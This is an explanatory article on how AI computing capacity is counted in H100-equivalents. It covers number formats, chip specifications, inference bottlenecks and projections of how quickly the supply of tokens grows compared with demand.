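# AI computing capacity in H100-equivalents: how it is measured, how fast it grows, and what continued progress costs

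## AI chips, computing power and exponential growth: the background

AI computing capacity is the amount of arithmetic that the world's AI chips can do per second. Companies use it to build and run AI systems. Analysts commonly measure it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors with the same peak computing power, and by that count it has multiplied within a few years. Epoch AI, the research organization that publishes the public dataset *AI Chip Sales*, describes the quantity of chips and its growth rate there as a key factor in the AI field's ability to do research and to train and deploy models. How much AI systems improve as capacity grows is a separate and more contested question.

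### What an AI chip does

A neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image generators, consists mostly of matrix multiplication. Each layer of the network multiplies a list of numbers by a large table of adjustable numbers (the parameters) and passes the result to the next layer. The chip computes each number in the result by multiplying many pairs of numbers and adding up the products. These sums don't depend on each other, so a chip with enough circuits can work on thousands of them at once.

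An AI chip is a processor built for this arithmetic. The best-known are Nvidia's data-center GPUs, which descend from graphics chips. Others include Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. In an Nvidia chip, most of this arithmetic is done by "tensor cores", circuits specialized for multiplying small matrices and adding up the results. The H100 has 528 of them, according to Nvidia (2022).

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers stored with a movable point, which lets the same format hold very large and very small values. Computing work is measured in FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), just as distance is measured in miles and speed in miles per hour. The terms are easy to confuse because chip makers write "FLOPS" or "teraFLOPS" for the rate, and "compute" can mean either the amount of work or the rate.

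Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) uses a high-end graphics card, the RTX 3090, to illustrate the scale of AI training. Running at full capacity for a year, the card would complete about 1.1 million petaFLOP (a petaFLOP is 10^15 operations), or roughly 35 trillion operations per second. The largest training run on record in January 2025 took 50 billion petaFLOP, or 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would require about 45,000 of these cards running for a year.

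No chip sustains its peak rate in practice, since it spends part of its time waiting for data or for other chips. The share of the peak that it does achieve is its utilization, so that

running time in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization).

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a version of this formula to estimate the cost of training runs. For the H800, a chip with the H100's peak rate but slower links and memory, they use a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s and assume a utilization of 15% to 35% in the main phase of training. At those values, a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP needs between 40 and 94 million chip-hours, which would take a developer with 20,000 such chips about 12 to 28 weeks.

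### Why narrower numbers are faster

A chip has several peak rates, one for each number format it supports. A floating-point number has one bit for the sign, a few for the exponent, which sets the scale, and the rest for the mantissa, which holds the digits. One common 8-bit format has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits. A 4-bit format with one sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit can represent only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

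In return, the designer saves space on the chip. *Pareto-Optimal Quantized ResNet Is Mostly 4-bit* (2021) explains that multiplying two n-bit integers takes roughly n² logic gates and adders, because the circuit has to combine every bit of one with every bit of the other. One 16-bit multiplier therefore occupies about as much silicon as four 8-bit ones. Narrow units are also faster because carries pass through fewer digits, and *Rethinking Numerical Representations for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adds that designers can use the freed area and power for more units working in parallel. An 8-bit number also takes half the storage of a 16-bit one, so memory can deliver twice as many to the arithmetic units each second.

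The square law applies only to the multipliers. Much of the rest of a chip shrinks in proportion to the width, so the usual rule of thumb, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* repeats, is that halving the precision doubles the throughput. Nvidia's specifications for the H100 and its newer chips show how far the rule holds. The figures are peak rates per chip in petaFLOP/s, for "dense" arithmetic. Nvidia often advertises higher "sparse" rates, which a chip reaches only when many of the numbers are zeros in a suitable pattern.

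| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.99 | 1.98 | none listed |
| B200 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 |
| B300 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Rubin (preliminary) | 4 | 17.5 | 35 |

The H100 and B200 follow the rule exactly. The B300 triples its rate between 8 and 4 bits, and Rubin more than quadruples its rate between 16 and 8. Nvidia has evidently devoted more of the newer chips to narrow formats at the expense of wide ones. Eight B200s together do 296 teraFLOP/s in the 64-bit arithmetic that many scientific simulations need, while eight B300s do 10. How much faster a new chip is therefore depends on the format. Rubin is about four times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic and nearly nine times as fast in 8-bit.

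Narrower numbers also reduce accuracy somewhat, and the loss is still measurable at 4 bits. For *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (word fragments, about four to every three English words), once mostly in 4-bit arithmetic and once in 8-bit. In the 4-bit format, each block of 16 numbers shares a finer-grained scale factor, which recovers much of the lost range, but the 4-bit model's prediction error was still slightly more than 1.5% higher. Training failed when Nvidia put all the main matrix layers into 4 bits, so the company kept about 16% of them in 16-bit form.

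A year later, in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best techniques then available and reduced the gap with 16-bit training to about 0.8% on one model and 1.2% on another. They too had to leave the last 15% of the layers in 16 bits, so a 4-bit peak rate somewhat overstates what a developer gains in training. AI formats also have little room left to shrink. They have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI judges that developers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025.

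### Training, inference and experiments

Training is the process that sets a model's parameters. A language model is given a passage and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. This repeats over trillions of tokens. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce output, one token at a time, with its parameters fixed.

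Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. Agrusa and colleagues explain that each of the main layers needs three matrix multiplications during training: one to compute the layer's output, one to pass the error back to the previous layer, and one to work out how the layer's own parameters should change. Inference needs only the first. Each matrix multiplication involves one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token, so inference takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter per token and training takes roughly 6. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, that is 350 billion FLOP for each token it generates and about a trillion for each token it is trained on.

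Developers want more compute for training because larger models trained on more data have tended to perform better, a pattern that researchers describe with scaling laws. Our World in Data reports estimates that GPT-2 was trained on about 4 billion tokens in 2019 and GPT-4 on almost 13 trillion in 2023. Models trained on more data also need more parameters, and the number of FLOP used in training grows with the product of the two.

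A training run ends, but inference demands more computing power as the number of users and the length of the model's output grow. Models such as OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, produce longer output because they work through a problem before answering.

Experiments are the least visible use of compute and, at some companies, the largest part of research spending. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for only 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. These are shares of spending, and the estimates have wide error bars. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher. In other figures, "training compute" normally means the final run alone, as it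 does in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*.

Experiments need so much computing power mainly because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives testing whether algorithms scale as its example of an expensive experiment. In the 4-bit work above, Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of their training recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better at first. With every layer in 4 bits, one of their models trained without trouble for 300 billion tokens and then diverged. A lab that had stopped the test early to save money would have picked the wrong method.

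All three uses add to demand for compute. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

### The arithmetic of exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. People often use the word to mean "fast", but exponential growth can be slow for a long time. If the factor is g per year and the quantity starts at N₀, then after t years it stands at N₀ × g^t. Setting g^t equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives the doubling time, and setting it equal to 100 gives the time for a hundredfold rise:

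doubling time = ln 2 / ln g years

time to grow a hundredfold = ln 100 / ln g years

The second is always 6.64 times the first, so a hundredfold rise is between six and seven doublings whatever the rate.

*Exponential growth* (2020), a primer from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, applies this to the UK's reported confirmed covid-19 cases before its first lockdown. Here are its counts at weekly intervals, with the weekly growth factor and base-10 logarithm added.

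| Date in 2020 | Cases to date | Factor over the week | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | 11 | | 1.04 |
| 1 March | 69 | 6.3 | 1.84 |
| 8 March | 469 | 6.8 | 2.67 |
| 15 March | 3,047 | 6.5 | 3.48 |
| 22 March | 10,312 | 3.4 | 4.01 |

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 10,000, and steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. The last column gives the values plotted on such a chart, which rise by about 0.8 a week for three weeks and then by 0.53 in the final week. The smaller rise means that growth had slowed, with the doubling time lengthening from about 2.6 days to 4. On an ordinary chart, growth instead appears fastest in the final week, which added over 7,000 new cases.

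The slope of the line gives the growth rate. CEBM fits a slope of 0.251 per day in natural logarithms, which is ln g with time in days. The doubling time is therefore 0.693 / 0.251 = 2.76 days, and a hundredfold rise should take 4.605 / 0.251 = 18.3 days. The actual count took 17 days to pass 1,100, a hundred times its starting value.

For AI chips, each period is a year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, it doubles every 0.693 / 0.916 = 0.76 years, or nine months, and rises a hundredfold in five years. A hundredfold rise would take 6.6 years at a factor of 2 and 3.3 years at a factor of 4, so fairly small disagreements about g change the projected date a lot. These figures assume that g stays constant, but in practice it eventually falls because whatever is growing runs short of something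 it needs.

### How to measure progress in AI systems

Computing capacity has a natural unit, but progress in AI can be measured in several ways that don't move together. Prediction error, or loss, is the average of −ln p over a body of text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Loss is precise and changes smoothly, but benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, come closer to measuring what users care about. Benchmarks are noisy, however, and their scores can't exceed 100%. In Nvidia's comparison, the 4-bit model had the worse loss but scored almost the same on a broad knowledge test (62.58% against 62.62%), better on grade-school mathematics and worse on code. An index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into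 one score per model, which makes it possible to compare models years apart. The evaluation organization METR instead estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the same sequence of models, task length can double repeatedly while a benchmark score rises slowly toward its ceiling and the loss falls by a few percent.

The remaining questions are how much AI computing capacity exists, how fast it is growing, and how much progress, by any of these measures, each further multiplication of it produces.

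## The H100-equivalent: definition and calculation

One GB300, which Nvidia began selling in 2025, has the same peak 8-bit speed as eight A100s, Nvidia's flagship of 2020. The number of chips in a fleet is therefore a poor guide to its capacity. Epoch AI adds up arithmetic speed instead and expresses the total in H100s:

H100e = sum over chip types of (number of chips × peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion)

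The formula divides by 1,979 trillion, the number of 8-bit operations an H100 can do per second. Google's TPUv7, for example, does about 2.3 times as many, so a million TPUv7s have a capacity of about 2.3 million H100e. The formula uses "operations" where other measures use FLOP because the 8-bit numbers can be either floating-point (FP8) or whole numbers (INT8).

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) lists a batch of 147,645 A100s from the first quarter of 2022 as 46,554 H100e. Each A100 therefore counts as 0.3153 H100e, the ratio of its 624 trillion operations per second to the H100's 1,979 trillion.

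One H100e running at its peak for a year would do about 6.2 × 10^22 8-bit operations. Epoch AI uses the unit both for chips sold and, in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, for the compute that developers use, whether or not they own it.

### Dense rates and headline rates

Nvidia's product page lists the H100's FP8 rate as 3,958 teraFLOP/s, exactly twice the figure in the formula, because it uses the sparse rate. To reach that rate, a developer first has to prune the network so that the tensor cores can skip multiplications by zero. Nvidia's *A100 datasheet* lists both the dense and sparse rates for that chip, 624 and 1,248.

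Dividing one sparse rate by another gives the right ratio, but mixing sparse and dense rates does not, and Nvidia's pages for its newer systems make that mistake easy. The GB200 and GB300 are versions of the B200 and B300 that Nvidia pairs with its own CPUs, usually in racks of 72 chips. (Nvidia also uses "GB200" for a module with two of these chips; here it means a single chip.) For a GB200 rack, Nvidia lists a sparse FP8 rate of 720 petaFLOP/s, or 10 per chip. Dividing that by the H100's dense rate of 1.979 gives 5.05 H100e per chip, double the correct value of 2.53.

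The footnotes are not always reliable. Nvidia's page for the DGX GB300, a system with the same number of chips, labels 720 petaFLOP/s as the rate "without sparsity". This is probably a mistake, because it is hard to reconcile with other specifications. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, from a semiconductor research firm, lists both the GB200 and the GB300 at 5 dense petaFLOP/s, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* reports the same FP8 speed for the GB300 as for the GB200. Nvidia's own 4-bit figures for the GB200 rack also imply 5 dense petaFLOP/s per chip in 8-bit, since they come to 10 in 4-bit and the 8-bit rate is usually half the 4-bit rate.

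### Why the H100, and why 8 bits

Epoch AI uses a reference chip because "a million H100s" is easier to picture than 2 × 10^21 operations per second. It picked the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI compares chips on 8-bit arithmetic because, as far as it understands, major labs now use this format widely for both inference and training.

The evidence on training is more mixed. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP, describes FP8 as the leading training format but also as still in early adoption, with most models trained in 16 bits. The choice of format doesn't change the H100e count for most chips because, like the H100, they run twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so their ratio to the H100 stays the same.

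### A mixed fleet, worked in full

A hypothetical company has 100,000 chips of seven types. The A100's rate comes from Nvidia's data sheet, the H20's from IFP, the TPUv7's from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, and the rest from SemiAnalysis.

| Chip | Number | Dense 8-bit rate (trillion per second) | H100e per chip | H100e in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 20,000 | 624 | 0.315 | 6,306 |
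| H100 | 30,000 | 1,979 | 1 | 30,000 |
| H200 | 10,000 | 1,979 | 1 | 10,000 |
| H20 | 10,000 | 296 | 0.150 | 1,496 |
| GB200 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.527 | 25,265 |
| GB300 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.527 | 25,265 |
| TPUv7 | 10,000 | 4,614 | 2.331 | 23,315 |
| Total | 100,000 | | | 121,647 |

The fleet has a capacity of about 122,000 H100e. The GB200s, GB300s and TPUv7s are 30% of the chips and supply 61% of the computing power, while the A100s are 20% of the chips and supply 5%.

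According to IFP, xAI's Colossus had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s in June 2025. By the same arithmetic, these 230,000 chips equal about 276,000 H100e. The H100s and H200s, both Hopper-generation chips, were 87% of the units and a little over 72% of the computing power.

### Hard cases

The H200 is an H100 with better memory. SemiAnalysis lists 141 GB of memory against the H100's 80 GB, and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second against 3.35. The formula doesn't include memory capacity or bandwidth, so an H200 counts as exactly 1 H100e, even though IFP reports that Nvidia claims up to twice the H100's throughput on some language-model inference. The equal weighting is practical because Nvidia doesn't publish separate sales figures for the two chips, so You and colleagues put them in one category. Getting the split wrong can't change the total for a given number of chips.

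The H20 is a more extreme case. Nvidia designed it for China and cut its arithmetic speed to fit under US export thresholds, but left it with fast memory. At 296 trillion operations per second, it counts for 0.15 H100e, less than half as much as an A100. You et al. estimate that an H20 cost around $12,000 in 2024 and an H100 or H200 around $28,000. H20 buyers thus paid about $82,000 per H100e, nearly three times the price of an H100. Some of that premium must come from export rules, which left Chinese buyers with few alternatives. But IFP judges the H20 highly competitive on price for some inference work, where memory bandwidth matters more than arithmetic. A million H20s would add 150,000 H100e to the world total, which clearly understates their capacity for that kind of work.

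The words "FP8 or INT8" in the definition matter because a chip's ratings in the two formats can differ widely. For the GB300 rack, Nvidia lists 720 petaFLOP/s in FP8 but only 24 quadrillion operations per second in INT8, a thirtieth as many. In INT8 alone, a GB300 would count for less than a tenth of an H100. Some of Google's chips are instead faster in INT8. Google Cloud lists the TPU v6e at 918 teraFLOP/s in both FP8 and 16-bit arithmetic, while StorageReview's *Google Ironwood TPU* lists a combined INT8/FP8 rate of 1,836, presumably the integer rate. The v6e is worth 0.46 H100e by the first figure and 0.93 by the second. You and colleagues use the highest rating available at 8 bits or more, which favors 0.93 for the v6e and the FP8 rate for the GB300.

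Sometimes a chip's exact version is uncertain. You et al. treat all B200s and B300s as GB200s and GB300s, which are rated about 10% faster, because most buyers choose the GB rack systems. A standalone B200 is rated at 4,500 trillion operations per second, or 2.27 H100e. IFP uses this lower rate to convert its estimate of 3.1 million Blackwell chips (B200s, B300s and their GB versions) installed by the end of 2025. The result is 7.0 million H100e, compared with 7.8 million at the GB rate of 5,000 trillion operations per second.

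The 8-bit rates for Huawei's chips are estimates. Published 16-bit figures for the Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 teraFLOP/s depending on the variant, and You et al. double them to get the 8-bit rate. They found no published INT8 figure for the newer 910C, so they assume its 8-bit rate is also twice its 16-bit rate, or 1,500 to 1,600 trillion operations per second. If that is right, a 910C equals 0.76 to 0.81 H100e.

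### Chips and gigawatts

Chip counts and H100e grow at different rates whenever a manufacturer changes chip generations. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100e because a larger share of the chips were powerful models.

Power is the usual measure for data centers, and a gigawatt buys more arithmetic with every generation. The A100 has a rated maximum of 400 watts, the H100 700 and the GB300 1,400. If the chips alone draw a gigawatt at these ratings, it will run

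- 2.5 million A100s, or 0.79 million H100e
- 1.43 million H100s, or 1.43 million H100e
- 714,000 GB300s, or 1.8 million H100e.

A figure in gigawatts may also cover more than the chips. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* puts an H100's consumption at 1.37 kilowatts, including its share of the host processor, network cards and cooling. Epoch AI estimates that a whole data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the earlier Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and H200s, at about 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

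Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI compute at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that this capacity requires over 10 gigawatts, or about 670 watts per H100e. The power figure appears to cover only the chips' rated power, in which case the data centers housing them would need roughly 20 gigawatts.

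### Other ways to count arithmetic

Pilz and colleagues measure capacity in 16-bit FLOP/s. Otherwise they use Epoch AI's method, adding up the advertised dense rates of all the chips. Their data start in 2019, and over the period they cover, training moved from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic and only partly to 8-bit. Dividing their figures by the H100's 16-bit rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s converts them into H100-equivalents. The earlier Colossus, at 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s, comes to about 202,000, which matches its 200,000 chips apart from rounding.

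US export rules use "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in the number format. This is meant to make formats comparable, since a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as wide gets the same score. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. According to IFP, that is almost ten times the current threshold.

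A count could also use each chip's 4-bit rate. The H100 can store 4-bit numbers but has to multiply them in 8 bits, so its 4-bit rate is the same as its 8-bit rate, 1,979 trillion operations per second.

The four methods give these values per chip, with the H100 set to 1 in each. The TPP values use each chip's highest-scoring format. The H20's 16-bit value assumes that its rate halves as the H100's does. Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, has only preliminary specifications.

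| Chip | 8-bit (H100e) | 16-bit | 4-bit | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| H100, H200 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TPUv7 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| GB200 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| GB300 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 7.58 | 3.79 |
| Rubin | 8.84 | 4.04 | 17.7 | 8.84 |

Epoch AI argues that the choice of format doesn't matter in most cases, because peak speeds usually follow the halving rule. The 8-bit, 16-bit and TPP columns are consistent with this for the rows down to the GB200. The 100,000-chip fleet is equivalent to about 122,000 H100s at either 8 or 16 bits.

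Measured by 4-bit arithmetic, the same fleet comes to 204,000 H100-equivalents, and the chips rank differently. A TPUv7 is nearly as fast as a GB200 in 8-bit arithmetic but less than half as fast in 4-bit. The GB300 matches the GB200 in 8-bit and is 50% faster in 4-bit. The A100 also gains on the H100, because it has a 4-bit integer mode that Nvidia dropped from the H100.

Whether the 4-bit column is the better guide depends on how much 4-bit arithmetic developers do. As of December 2025, industry experts had told IFP that AI companies were not yet using Blackwell's extra 4-bit speed to train models. In inference, models that mixed 4-bit numbers with wider ones still had to run many of their multiplications at the slower rates. These slower operations take up most of the time, which limits the gain from partial use of 4-bit arithmetic. A GB300 that did half its operations in 4 bits and half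 in 8 would average 7,500 trillion per second, or 3.79 H100e. This equals its TPP value, so TPP would suit a developer with about that mix. For a developer that works only in 8 bits, the TPP value is 50% too high. IFP warns that TPP can mislead in comparisons between generations because it treats operations in different formats as interchangeable.

Counting chips in 4 bits instead of 8 can more than double an estimate. IFP estimated that, with no chip exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China if Blackwell chips were counted in 8 bits, and 49 times as much if they were counted in 4 bits. An earlier IFP report that used TPP estimated 31 times as much.

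With Rubin, the choice between 8 and 16 bits matters too. A company that replaced its GB300s with the same number of Rubins would multiply its capacity by 3.5 in H100e but by only 1.6 in 16-bit FLOP/s. As companies install Rubins, total H100e will therefore grow faster than 16-bit capacity, and developers who still train in 16 bits will get only the smaller increase.

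## Why equal H100-equivalents can do unequal work

Two chips with the same H100e value, such as the H100 and H200, can do different amounts of work. They share a processor die, according to IFP, but the H200 has newer memory, in six stacks instead of five. Its arithmetic units therefore spend less time waiting for data, so it runs inference faster.

### What keeps chips below their peak

Utilization falls whenever the arithmetic units have to wait, whether for data, for other chips or for the software to start the next operation.

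Memory size limits how many users a group of chips can serve at once. The chips have to hold the model's parameters and, for each active user, a "KV cache" of intermediate results for the text so far, so that they don't have to reprocess that text for every new token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Emberson and Sevilla, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. Stored in 4 bits, the parameters take up 500 GB, and the cache needs about 35 MB per thousand tokens. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, which leaves 140 GB for caches. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB, which leaves 628 GB. If each user's conversation is 262,000 tokens long, the first server has room for 15 users and the second for 68, though both count as 8 H100e.

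Memory bandwidth limits how quickly parameters and caches reach the arithmetic units. The next table divides each chip's memory size and bandwidth by its H100e value. The A100's figures come from GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026*, the GB300's from Emberson and Sevilla, and the rest from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*.

| Chip | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Memory per H100e (GB) | Bandwidth per H100e (TB/s) |
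|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 80 | 2.0 | 254 | 6.3 |
| H100 | 80 | 3.35 | 80 | 3.4 |
| H200 | 141 | 4.8 | 141 | 4.8 |
| B200 | 180 | 8 | 79 | 3.5 |
| GB300 | 288 | 8 | 114 | 3.2 |

A100s totaling a million H100e have almost twice the memory bandwidth of GB300s totaling a million H100e, because Nvidia has increased arithmetic speed faster than bandwidth. The advantage of its newest chips in inference must therefore come partly from something else.

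One possible reason is the speed of the links between chips. Kimi K2.6, like many large models, is a "mixture of experts", which means it has many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. When the experts sit on different chips, the chips must constantly exchange tokens. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)*, a blog post from February 2026, attributes much of Blackwell's lead to the fast network that joins 72 chips in a rack. It cites benchmark results up to 100 times better than a strong H100 baseline, while the peak 8-bit speeds differ by a factor of 2.5. The 100-fold figure is a best case and includes the benefit of 4-bit arithmetic. A large rack also saves memory because its chips can share one copy of the model. Kimi K2.6's parameters fill 78% of the memory in an eight-H100 server but only 2.4% of the memory in a GB300 rack.

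### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Emberson and Sevilla's inference model shows which limit applies when. They assume that the chips can calculate and move data at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

total time = max(time for arithmetic, time for moving data)

Their example is a rack of 72 GB200s, with a peak of 720 petaFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic and a memory bandwidth of 576 TB/s. Each user sends an 8,000-token prompt and gets a 1,000-token answer.

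The rack first processes the prompt, a stage called prefill. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token, so at 2 FLOP per parameter the prompt takes about 5 × 10^14 FLOP, or 0.7 milliseconds at peak speed. Attention, the step in which each token draws on earlier ones, brings this to about 1 millisecond per user. The rack reads the 500 GB of parameters once for the whole batch of users, which takes 0.9 milliseconds, and writes the cache in 0.0005 milliseconds per user. For 100 users, prefill therefore takes about 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and about 1 millisecond of data movement.

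Writing the answer, or decoding, reverses the balance. The model produces one token at a time, and for each one the rack has to read all the parameters again, along with every user's cache. Over 1,000 tokens, the parameters take 868 milliseconds however many users there are, and the caches add 0.5 milliseconds per user. The arithmetic takes at most 0.5 milliseconds per user. (Emberson and Sevilla give 0.3 at one point but use 0.5 in their totals.)

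Providers can overlap the two stages by using the arithmetic units that are idle during decoding to read the next users' prompts. For a batch of B users, the time in milliseconds is then

time per batch = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B)

The first term is the arithmetic and the second the data movement. These are the results for four batch sizes, if the rack runs at its peak rates:

| Users in the batch | Arithmetic (ms) | Data movement (ms) | Arithmetic capacity in use | Output of the rack (tokens/s) | Output per user (tokens/s) |
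|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 919 | 16% | 109,000 | 1,088 |
| 400 | 600 | 1,069 | 56% | 374,000 | 936 |
| 869 | 1,304 | 1,304 | 100% | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,869 | 100% | 667,000 | 333 |

With 100 users, the rack leaves five-sixths of its arithmetic capacity idle, and faster arithmetic units wouldn't help. As the number of users grows, each read of the parameters serves more of them, until arithmetic becomes the limit at 869 users. Adding users beyond that point doesn't increase the rack's total token output, and each user waits longer.

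Longer prompts reduce the number of users at which arithmetic becomes the limit, because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, arithmetic becomes the limit at 130 users.

Software can change the limit too. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks the guesses in a single pass. Each correct guess saves a full reading of the parameters, though the technique adds some arithmetic. Emberson and Sevilla estimate that good implementations triple decoding speed at a given batch size and raise total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2, but only while memory is the bottleneck. Costs can fall by much more for users who need fast answers. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* reports that, at 150 tokens per second per user, a built-in version of the technique cut the cost of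 a million tokens on GB300s from about $2.35 to $0.11.

### How fast the chips run in practice

No rack reaches these theoretical rates. Emberson and Sevilla therefore calibrated their model against InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* explains that it runs open models on real hardware and publishes the settings and logs for each result. Emberson and Sevilla used 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6, on Nvidia chips. They fitted three numbers to these runs:

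- Chips achieve 65% of their peak arithmetic speed when arithmetic is the limit.
- They achieve 30% of their peak memory bandwidth when memory is the limit.
- Each step of decoding takes an extra 5 milliseconds, whatever the batch size.

The bandwidth figure is low partly because it also accounts for the time chips spend exchanging data, which the model doesn't include separately. These corrections lower the estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 to 400,000 output tokens per second.

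Emberson and Sevilla then scaled up to the 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s they estimate were sold by the end of 2025. They required at least 35 tokens per second for each user.

| Prompt length (tokens) | Answer length (tokens) | Output of all the chips (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 billion |

The chips in every row total about 8.6 million H100e, but their output varies by a factor of 40, mostly because longer prompts take more work to process. If prompt tokens are counted too, the chips process about 180 billion tokens per second in the first row and 65 billion in the last, a difference of less than a factor of three.

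The calibration has weak points. Before calibration, the model overestimated the speed of the benchmark runs by a factor of five on average. The error was smaller for the runs with the highest output, but the fastest Kimi runs used systems much smaller than a full 72-chip rack, so the totals extrapolate beyond the data. The calibration also uses a single efficiency for all chips and settings, although software uses some chips better than others.

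### Supply and demand for tokens

Emberson and Sevilla project supply from two trends. The arithmetic capacity of the world's AI chips was growing 3.4x a year, and their total memory bandwidth was growing 4.1x. The slower trend limits growth in the long run, so they conclude that the capacity to serve a fixed model grows about 3.4x a year for both short and long prompts.

Epoch AI calculates the bandwidth trend by multiplying the chips shipped each quarter by the bandwidth of each type. The hardest part is dividing the Hopper shipments between H100s and H200s. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve for the switch between them to six pieces of evidence, including reports that H200s made up about 55% of Hopper shipments in late 2024. When it varied the specifications of chips that come in several versions, 90% of the growth estimates fell between 4.0x and 4.5x. The total excludes Groq and Cerebras,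 whose chips keep data in memory on the processor itself. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* reports that Groq's chip can move 150 terabytes per second but has no external high-bandwidth memory, so a total of external bandwidth would miss it even if Groq were included.

Demand is harder to measure. Emberson and Sevilla have several proxies:

- Google claimed to process 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products. If prompts are eight times as long as answers, that is about 130 million output tokens.
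- The newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion per second. Both this total and Google's had been growing by about 10x a year.
- Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or perhaps a million output tokens per person per day. Some Apple engineers reportedly had an allowance of $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If every software engineer who uses AI daily matched one of these levels, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

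If demand grows 10x a year and supply grows 3.4x, the ratio of demand to supply would almost triple each year. Emberson and Sevilla infer that a "compute crunch" is near, in which tokens from the largest models become more expensive and everyday users move to smaller ones. At the longest prompts, Blackwell chips could supply 0.5 billion tokens per second, which is already well below the upper estimate of engineers' demand.

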